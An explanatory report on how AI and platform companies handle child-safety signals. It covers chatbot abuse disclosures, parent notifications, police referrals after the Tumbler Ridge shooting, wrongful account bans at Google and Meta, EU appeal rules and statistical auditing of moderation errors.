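A child may also disclose abuse to a chatbot when no adult suspects anything. The Tech Coalition has published guidance, commissioned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Only telling the child to talk to their parents would be dangerous if a parent is the abuser.

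### When the parent may be the danger

In June 2026, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son with ChatGPT. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The alert reached Brazil on 16 June, and police arrested him three days later, the day before he allegedly planned to kill the boy, according to Diario UNO's *Un padre latinoamericano planeó el asesinato de su hijo con una IA*. Alerting the family instead of the police could have warned the suspect.

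The case also shows how an uncertain warning can harm the person reported. The man spent 54 days in custody, denies any intention to hurt his son, and was free under electronic monitoring without formal charges when LBCI's *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله* covered the case. LBCI explains that Brazilian law does not usually punish preparation alone. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* reports his lawyer's objection that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The objection is fair whatever the man intended, because a reader who sees only his messages cannot tell whether he was answering a question or following a suggestion. A company should disclose both sides of the relevant part of the conversation.

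Before telling a parent anything, a reviewer should look for signs that the danger is at home. For example, the child may name a relative, fear being beaten or thrown out, or appear in an image that someone else seems to have taken in the child's bedroom. A notice could also out a gay teenager to parents who would react violently. In any of these cases, the company should report to the police or NCMEC and explain why it hasn't told the parents.

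Many sextortion victims are reluctant to tell a parent, and offenders rely on that reluctance, according to NCJTC, a US training centre for police. Reluctance alone is therefore not a sign of danger at home. If there are no other signs, the platform can ask the child which trusted adult they would like to involve. It should word the question neutrally in case someone else is reading the screen.

### OpenAI's notifications to parents

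OpenAI notifies parents mainly about self-harm, not sexual exploitation. According to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents cannot see their teenager's conversations by default, but the company may notify them if its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It shares only what parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the trigger for notifying a parent as possible signs of "acute distress". The parent and teenager must have linked accounts, and the notice goes out by email, text message, push notification or all three. The post does not explain what reviewers do if a parent may be causing the distress. A company with such a system should let reviewers withhold the notice in those cases and escalate instead.

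In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Slow human review could explain the late alerts. The missing ones could mean that the software never flagged the conversation or that a reviewer dismissed it, and each problem would need a different remedy. Later that month, OpenAI said it also plans to notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

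### OpenAI's police referrals before and after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but its reviewers decided against referring her to the police. The case is a well-documented example of such a decision, though it concerns violence rather than sexual exploitation.

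In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) gives the company's version of events. Software flagged the user, and reviewers considered both whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed her account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. According to The Logic, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had discussed whether to alert Canadian police. More human review under the same rule might well have led to the same decision.

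Under the more flexible criteria O'Leary described, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can treat the risk as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under these criteria. OpenAI's April post confirms the flexible rule and describes an added stage between ordinary review and referral, in which staff investigate serious cases further and assess the risk against structured criteria. The risk must still be imminent and credible.

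It is easy to claim in hindsight that the new rule would have caught the case, and nobody outside OpenAI can check this or see how many harmless users the rule would also have caught. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when the rules changed. If they changed before the attack, OpenAI could have gone back to recently banned accounts and found this one. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reported that Canada's AI minister later asked the company to review past cases under the new rules. Any platform that lowers its threshold for urgent cases should also review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

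Banning her also did not stop her from using ChatGPT. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Closing an account stops the company from seeing what a person is doing but makes no one safer offline, so a reviewer who bans someone for planning harm should always record a separate decision about whether to tell the police.

### Objections from privacy and child-safety advocates

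Critics of police referrals doubt that companies can recognise a real threat. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, AI safety researcher Fazl Barez argues that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, points out that therapists, who may have a duty to warn potential victims, are trained and licensed to assess threats, while AI companies are not. She also warns that biased software could flag minority groups more often.

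Human review partly answers Barez's objection, because he thinks patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat, and OpenAI's reviewers can look at such patterns. Sharma's objection is harder to answer, because the company chooses its own experts and nobody outside it checks their decisions. Some reformers propose independent bodies to set the rules or assess flagged threats. These would help more than extra staff at the company, though an outside body would have to work through the night to be useful in an emergency.

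Another objection is that people will stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might report them. This could especially harm teenagers. A girl who fears that her parents will get a message may never mention the man who is threatening her, and then neither the company nor her parents can help. Limiting what a notice reveals reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Companies should tell teenagers in advance what could lead to a notice, who would receive it and what it would leave out. Common Sense Media's findings raise the opposite concern, that families may rely on alerts that never come. Parents can't judge how much to rely on a company's alerts unless it publishes how often they are late or missing.

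The experts LBCI cites want intervention only when a threat is direct and concrete. This rule would protect people who write violent nonsense to a chatbot, as the Brazilian farmer says he did, but it resembles the threshold OpenAI's reviewers applied in June 2025. No rule can avoid both false alarms and missed threats when the messages look alike, so it is better to investigate vague threats more closely and call the police only if the investigation finds a credible danger.

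The law leaves much of the decision about when to escalate to the companies. British Columbia and families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims are suing OpenAI, but American courts have not clearly extended the duty to warn to AI companies. Bryan Choi, a law professor, doubts that a chatbot has the special relationship with its user that such a duty requires. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that enforceable obligations are needed because OpenAI's practice falls short of its promises. OpenAI is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

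OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. The share of referrals that police judged credible and a check of cases that reviewers decided not to refer would be far more useful than the total for estimating how often reviewers refer cases unnecessarily or miss real danger.

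## Suspending accounts, hearing appeals and auditing errors

When a platform wrongly closes an account for child exploitation, the user can lose years of email and photographs, customers who knew them only through the account, and access to other services that send login codes to it. If the platform has also reported the user, the police may search the user's records. Even users the police never contact may fear a police visit, or worry about what friends and employers would think.

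One mistake can also lead a platform to disable other accounts. Natalie Martinez first lost an account promoting her son's soccer team. Meta then disabled her other accounts, and she lost touch with a support group for her daughter's diabetes, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*. WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram* reported that Meta disabled the accounts of a mother in Atlanta and her teenage daughter.

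### The father who photographed his son's infection

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of a father in San Francisco, whom it calls Mark. In February 2021, he noticed that his toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. He photographed it with his Android phone to track it, and the phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. His wife arranged a video appointment, and a nurse asked her to send pictures for the doctor to see beforehand. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

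Two days later, Google disabled Mark's account. He lost more than ten years of email, contacts and photographs. His phone plan was also with Google, so he lost his number, and without it he couldn't get the security codes for his other accounts. The notice mentioned "harmful content" and linked to a list of possible reasons. Mark guessed the right one and explained the infection in an appeal. Google rejected the appeal within days and gave no reason.

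Google's classifier had flagged the photographs as possible new CSAM, and under Google's procedure a reviewer would have confirmed them before the company reported him. The newspaper's reporter, who saw the pictures, thought the decision to flag them was understandable. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, but the reviewers saw no rash or redness. The boy's symptom was swelling, so the absence of a rash did not rule out a medical purpose.

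Google then searched the rest of the account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Google considered the video problematic too. Mark couldn't remember it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

The reviewers didn't find out why Mark had taken the photographs. His wife had sent them to the clinic from her own phone, so the messages that explained the photographs may not have been in his Google account. Mark could have supplied those messages if Google had asked.

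The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for Mark's searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that arrived in December, ten months after the search.

He appealed again and enclosed the police report. Google refused again and later told him it would permanently delete the account. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 it might cost.

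A father in Houston had almost the same experience, starting one day after Mark's. He had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request, and the police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the paediatrician. Google stood by both decisions. Neither father recovered his account, though one retrieved some of the data Google had given the police, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

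The digital rights group EFF argued that Google's employees had failed as well as its software. Google's reviewers were supposed to check whether pictures met the federal definition of CSAM, and the police report was new evidence on that question. Google should at least have had someone else reconsider the case, even if its rules are stricter than criminal law and a police decision doesn't oblige it to restore an account.

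### What Google changed

In late 2022, Google announced changes to its appeals process and began telling users more about why it had suspended them. The following year, a seven-year-old boy in Australia accepted a dare and uploaded a video of his bare bottom to YouTube. Google suspended the account of his mother, Jennifer Watkins, citing child exploitation, and she lost her email, documents and photographs. She explained that her sons had uploaded the video, but Google rejected her repeated appeals, according to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. Google restored the account a day after a reporter asked about it.

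Clearer notice let Watkins give a relevant explanation, but it did not change the result. Customer service agents told her that the video broke the rules even if a child had uploaded it innocently. Reviewers hearing an appeal also have to consider whether the penalty is fair. Google could have removed the video and restricted the YouTube channel without cutting Watkins, a medical worker, off from messages about her shifts.

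PiunikaWeb (2026) reported new complaints from dozens of people who said Google had disabled their accounts over harmless family pictures. Most of these complaints come from Reddit and nobody has verified them, so they do not show whether Google's error rate has changed.

### Meta's bans in 2025

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, many of them for child exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster and over 36,000 signed a petition.

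In May, Instagram banned a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, for child exploitation. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, the company banned him again, from Facebook as well as Instagram. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account.

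These totals include bans for reasons other than exploitation. The BBC's examples include a woman with a dress shop, banned under Meta's "account integrity" rules, and a cancer patient, banned under its cybersecurity rules. Some of the people who signed the petition may also have broken the rules. The totals therefore can't be used to work out how often Meta's exploitation bans were mistaken, though they do show that many people felt wronged.

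Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with accounts. It did not explain the individual bans, though it often reversed them after the BBC asked about them. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, noted that Meta's guidelines now allowed it to disable an account merely for liking or saving abuse content. That change came in July, two months after Ryan's first ban, so it doesn't explain why he was banned.

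A small error rate could still produce this many complaints. Meta said it removed 4 million accounts worldwide in a year, according to The Wire's *Meta says it removed 160000 advertiser accounts in India* (2026). The article does not make clear whether Meta removed all of them for child exploitation. If it did, and 1% of the removals were wrong, Meta would have wrongly removed 40,000 accounts.

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, published its first decision about a permanent ban. The case concerned threats against a journalist, and the Board agreed with the ban. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) also describes more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation content. Others said they couldn't appeal or had never received an explanation. *Meta's Oversight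 Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026) reports that one person had not posted for weeks before being banned for exploitation.

The Board recommended giving users detailed reasons for bans, letting them appeal in writing, and prioritizing borderline cases for human review. It cannot hear those appeals itself because its rules don't let it accept complaints from users who have lost their accounts.

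### A fair order of steps

A platform can protect children without immediately cutting off everything a user has:

1. Limit the account and save the evidence. Block the flagged file and any risky contact, but leave email, phone service and login codes working where possible.
2. Have a reviewer examine the flag with enough context to judge it.
3. Decide separately whether the content breaks the rules and what should happen to the account.
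4. Tell the user the reason, as fully as is safe, and how to appeal.
5. Give the appeal to someone who did not make the first decision, and let the user send an explanation and documents.
6. If the appeal succeeds, restore the account, its data and any linked accounts.
7. Correct any report already sent to NCMEC or the police.

For exact matches to a well-checked list, a platform may reasonably close the account before anyone reviews the match. The appeal may then be the first time a person looks at the case, so two people should agree before the platform rejects the appeal.

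Limiting an account instead of closing it can also help investigators. If Mark had kept his email and phone number, the officer could have reached him. A temporary suspension is another option. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no penalty between its ordinary strike system and a permanent ban for the most serious violations.

The person hearing the appeal needs evidence that the first reviewer lacked, such as a message from a clinic, and should form a view before reading the first reviewer's reasons. They should also be able to restore the account without approval from whoever closed it.

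The platform should stop any scheduled deletion while an appeal is open. Even if it rejects the appeal, it can usually return harmless data such as contacts and tax documents. The digital archivist Jason Scott has argued that the law should require this, according to a 2023 post on Michael Tsai's blog, *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*. A company can't return CSAM, but that justifies withholding only the illegal files.

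Restoring an account doesn't correct records held elsewhere. NCMEC counted both fathers' sons among more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. A platform that reverses a decision should ask NCMEC to check whether it added the picture to its hash list, because another service could close an account over a listed picture. The user should get written confirmation of the correction. Google restored a Colorado mother's account after four months without telling her it was working again.

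### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to challenge an account suspension through a platform's free internal complaints system. If a complaint shows that the suspension was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

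Article 20 does not require someone other than the first reviewer to decide the appeal, and it does not specify how closely staff must supervise the software. Supervision would add little protection if an employee approved a hundred automated rejections with one click.

The rule also exempts most small companies and covers only services that make users' content available to the public, so it would probably not help a European whose pictures were in private cloud storage. For email and messaging, the EU's temporary rules on scanning require companies to offer a complaint process and tell affected users about their legal remedies.

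Users can also take some disputes to an independent body under Article 21. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It decided fewer than 150 of them after seeing the content, and overturned 35% of those suspensions. In most other cases, platforms did not send the content, so it ruled for the user by default. Its decisions aren't binding, and it does not accept disputes about CSAM.

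Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. An outside appeal is of little use if the company can prevent a real review by not replying.

### Whether notice and appeals help offenders

Telling users why they lost an account can help offenders. Someone who knows that a platform suspects them may destroy evidence on other devices or warn other people. They may also learn what to avoid next time.

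Closing the account creates much of this risk, whatever the notice says, because an offender will probably guess the reason. An innocent parent may have no idea why the account was closed. The mother in Colorado took weeks to discover that her nine-year-old had used an old phone to upload a video of himself.

A notice can give the type of violation, the date, the service involved, and whether the problem was a file, a message or a pattern of behaviour. It can also say whether a person reviewed the case. It should leave out the score, the threshold, the hash list and the name of anyone who complained.

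If notifying a user could endanger a child or an investigation, the platform can delay the notice. Secrecy is already common when governments ask for data. In the first half of 2025, 77.3% of the US government's 81,064 requests to Meta came with an order not to tell the user, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Those requests covered all kinds of crime and the orders did not concern account bans, but they show that investigators can ask for secrecy in particular cases. A delay should have a time limit, such as 14 days, after which someone has to justify extending it.

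Offenders can also lie in an appeal. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts for child exploitation, 20 of them wrongly. Ten of the 20 wronged users appeal, and so do 100 of the 980 users whose accounts were correctly closed. Reviewers restore 8 of the 10 wrongly closed accounts and mistakenly restore 3 of the 100 correctly closed ones.

If a wrongful closure causes 1,000 units of harm and clearing a true flag causes 200, as in the earlier illustration, these appeals prevent 8,000 units of harm and cause 600. At 15 minutes each, the 110 appeals take less than 28 hours. The platform could reduce the harm further by requiring a second person to approve each restoration.

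Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies, points out that paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. This is a good reason for a platform to keep such a picture out of public view, but a much weaker reason to close the parent's email account.

### Why reversed appeals don't measure the error rate

In the example above, 2% of the closures were wrong. The platform reversed 11 closures on appeal, which is 10% of the 110 appeals and 1.1% of the 1,000 closures. Neither figure is the error rate, because half of the wronged users never appealed, most appeals came from users who had broken the rules, and the appeal reviewers also made mistakes.

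The number of reversals can also rise even if decisions have not got worse. If clearer notices led all 20 wronged users to appeal, and reviewers still restored 80% of their accounts, reversals would rise from 11 to 19. A company could also reduce reversals by hiding the appeal button.

LinkedIn's lack of appeals in 2023 and 2024 doesn't show that its flags were accurate. According to EFF, LinkedIn reviewed 75 accounts reported to EU authorities because of hash matches in the second half of 2021 and confirmed CSAM in only 31. LinkedIn may have improved by 2023, but only the manual review could have revealed the earlier problem.

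### Auditing random samples

To measure its errors, a platform should have people judge a random sample of past decisions again, without seeing the original result. It needs separate samples of confirmed flags, cleared flags and unflagged items.

| Sample | What it shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flags | Users the platform wrongly acted against | Auditors may repeat the first reviewer's mistake |
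| Cleared flags | Real cases that reviewers dismissed | The file alone may not be enough evidence |
| Unflagged items | Abuse that the software missed | Abuse is very rare, and looking for it intrudes on innocent users |

When auditing unflagged items, the platform should keep to public posts and near misses where it can, because opening randomly chosen family photographs in private storage would be hard to justify.

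Suppose auditors recheck 3,000 randomly chosen confirmed flags and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The platform can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of decisions in the sample, which works only when auditors find no errors. If they do find some, the upper limit rises:

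| Errors found in 3,000 decisions | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

Even under a 0.1% error limit, a company that closes a million accounts could wrongly close 1,000 of them.

One kind of flag can also have a higher error rate than the overall limit. If only 150 of the 3,000 decisions concern family or medical photographs, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for those photographs is below about 2%. To establish a limit of 0.1% for them, a platform would need to sample about 3,000 such decisions and find no errors.

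The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every mistake. If they miss half, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%. Auditors should therefore see the surrounding messages and any evidence from an appeal, and the platform can also test them with seeded cases.

A platform that wants to know how many users it has wronged should sample accounts instead of files. Suppose 1,000 accounts have one flagged file each and another 10 have 1,000 each. About 91% of a random sample of files would come from those 10 accounts, so the audit would provide little information about the other 1,000 users.

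An annual sample can also miss a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. A sample of 3,000 decisions spread over a year includes only about eight from any one day. A platform also needs daily checks for sudden changes and should recheck every decision a known bug may have affected.

An audit can show how many mistakes the appeals process misses. Suppose a platform closes 50,000 accounts in a year, and auditors find 15 errors in a sample of 3,000. The error rate is about 0.5%, so the platform probably closed about 250 accounts wrongly, with a likely range of 140 to 410. If appeals restored only 60 of those accounts, about 190 innocent users are still locked out. The platform should look for what the 15 errors have in common and recheck similar cases, even if those users never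 appealed.

### What companies should publish

Large platforms publish some useful figures about their mistakes, but seldom enough to judge how well they review child-safety flags.

| Measure | Example of what a company has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by type of flag | Meta: over 90% of removals correct on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram | A separate figure for child safety |
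| Share reviewed before action | Amazon: reviewers verify all hash matches on Amazon Photos | How many matches they reject |
| Reviewer disagreement | None in Amazon's 2025 report or Meta's two summaries | How often two independent reviewers differ |
| Reversals | Meta: 1,800 of 1.5 million decisions in the EU in 2024 | Errors that nobody appealed |
| Retracted reports | Amazon: 1,093,671 for 2025 | An error rate for its new system |
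| Time to urgent action | Amazon: 1.22 days on average after a hotline's notice | Times for urgent cases |

Meta first reported its precision figures in late 2025. They cover removals of posts and other content under all its rules, so they don't measure how often it wrongly bans someone for child exploitation. Meta also doesn't explain in that report how it selected and judged the removals it checked.

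Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is close to a false-positive rate, so it looks small even though about 1 in 10 removals was wrong. If people posted 200 billion items that quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

Amazon publishes unusually clear figures on flags from hotlines. In 2025 it received 676 hotline notifications of possible CSAM and confirmed 595, or 88%. Its average response time of 1.22 days is less helpful, because an average can hide an emergency that waited a week. For urgent cases, companies should publish the median response time and the slowest 5%.

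NCMEC notes that platforms do not typically disclose how much material each detection method found. Without those counts, outsiders can't tell whether easy hash matches are raising the overall precision and masking a much less accurate classifier. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate, but a single average for all moderation would not show the classifier's accuracy separately.

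The figures companies publish can be wrong. Grimm compared companies' counts of their CyberTipline reports with NCMEC's and checked whether companies had changed their past figures. About half of the organisations he surveyed published meaningful and reasonably accurate data. The others published nothing or had serious problems with their data.

Companies should publish each rate with the counts and method used to calculate it. A useful entry for near matches might read: "40,000 flags, all reviewed before any report; 600 rejected; audit of 3,000 confirmed flags found 4 errors." Readers could calculate the error rate from these counts, and the company would find it harder to use a good average to hide a weak classifier.
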